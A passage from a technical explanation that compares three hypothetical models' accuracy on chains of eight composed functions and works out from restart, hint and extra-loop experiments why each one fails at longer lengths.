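| Eighth step, after seven correct results | 95% | 87% | Not applicable |
| Last five of eight functions in a new prompt, with the correct starting value | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Length 8 with four extra loops | 66% | 66% | 98% |

Model A makes independent errors. Its accuracy is 0.95^k at every length k, including the training length, and after a restart it scores 77%, the same as on any other chain of five. Longer chains aren't a particular problem for this model, and improving it requires making single steps more accurate.

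Model B makes no errors in the first five steps but gets each later step wrong 13% of the time, so its accuracy at length 8 is 0.87³, or 66%. Giving it the correct earlier results does not fix the later errors, but restarting it does, so the model applies the functions well but fails to track its position in the chain after the fifth step. Starting index labels at random numbers during training would be a sensible remedy to try.

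Model C has too few loops. It handles five functions in one pass, and four more loops let it answer nearly all chains of eight. In its failed runs, the logit lens might show the seventh value but not the eighth after the usual number of loops. Writing out intermediate results instead of running more loops would require the model to learn a new format.

More training on the same chains of up to five functions could improve model A. Models B and C already answer those chains perfectly, so they would learn almost nothing from it.
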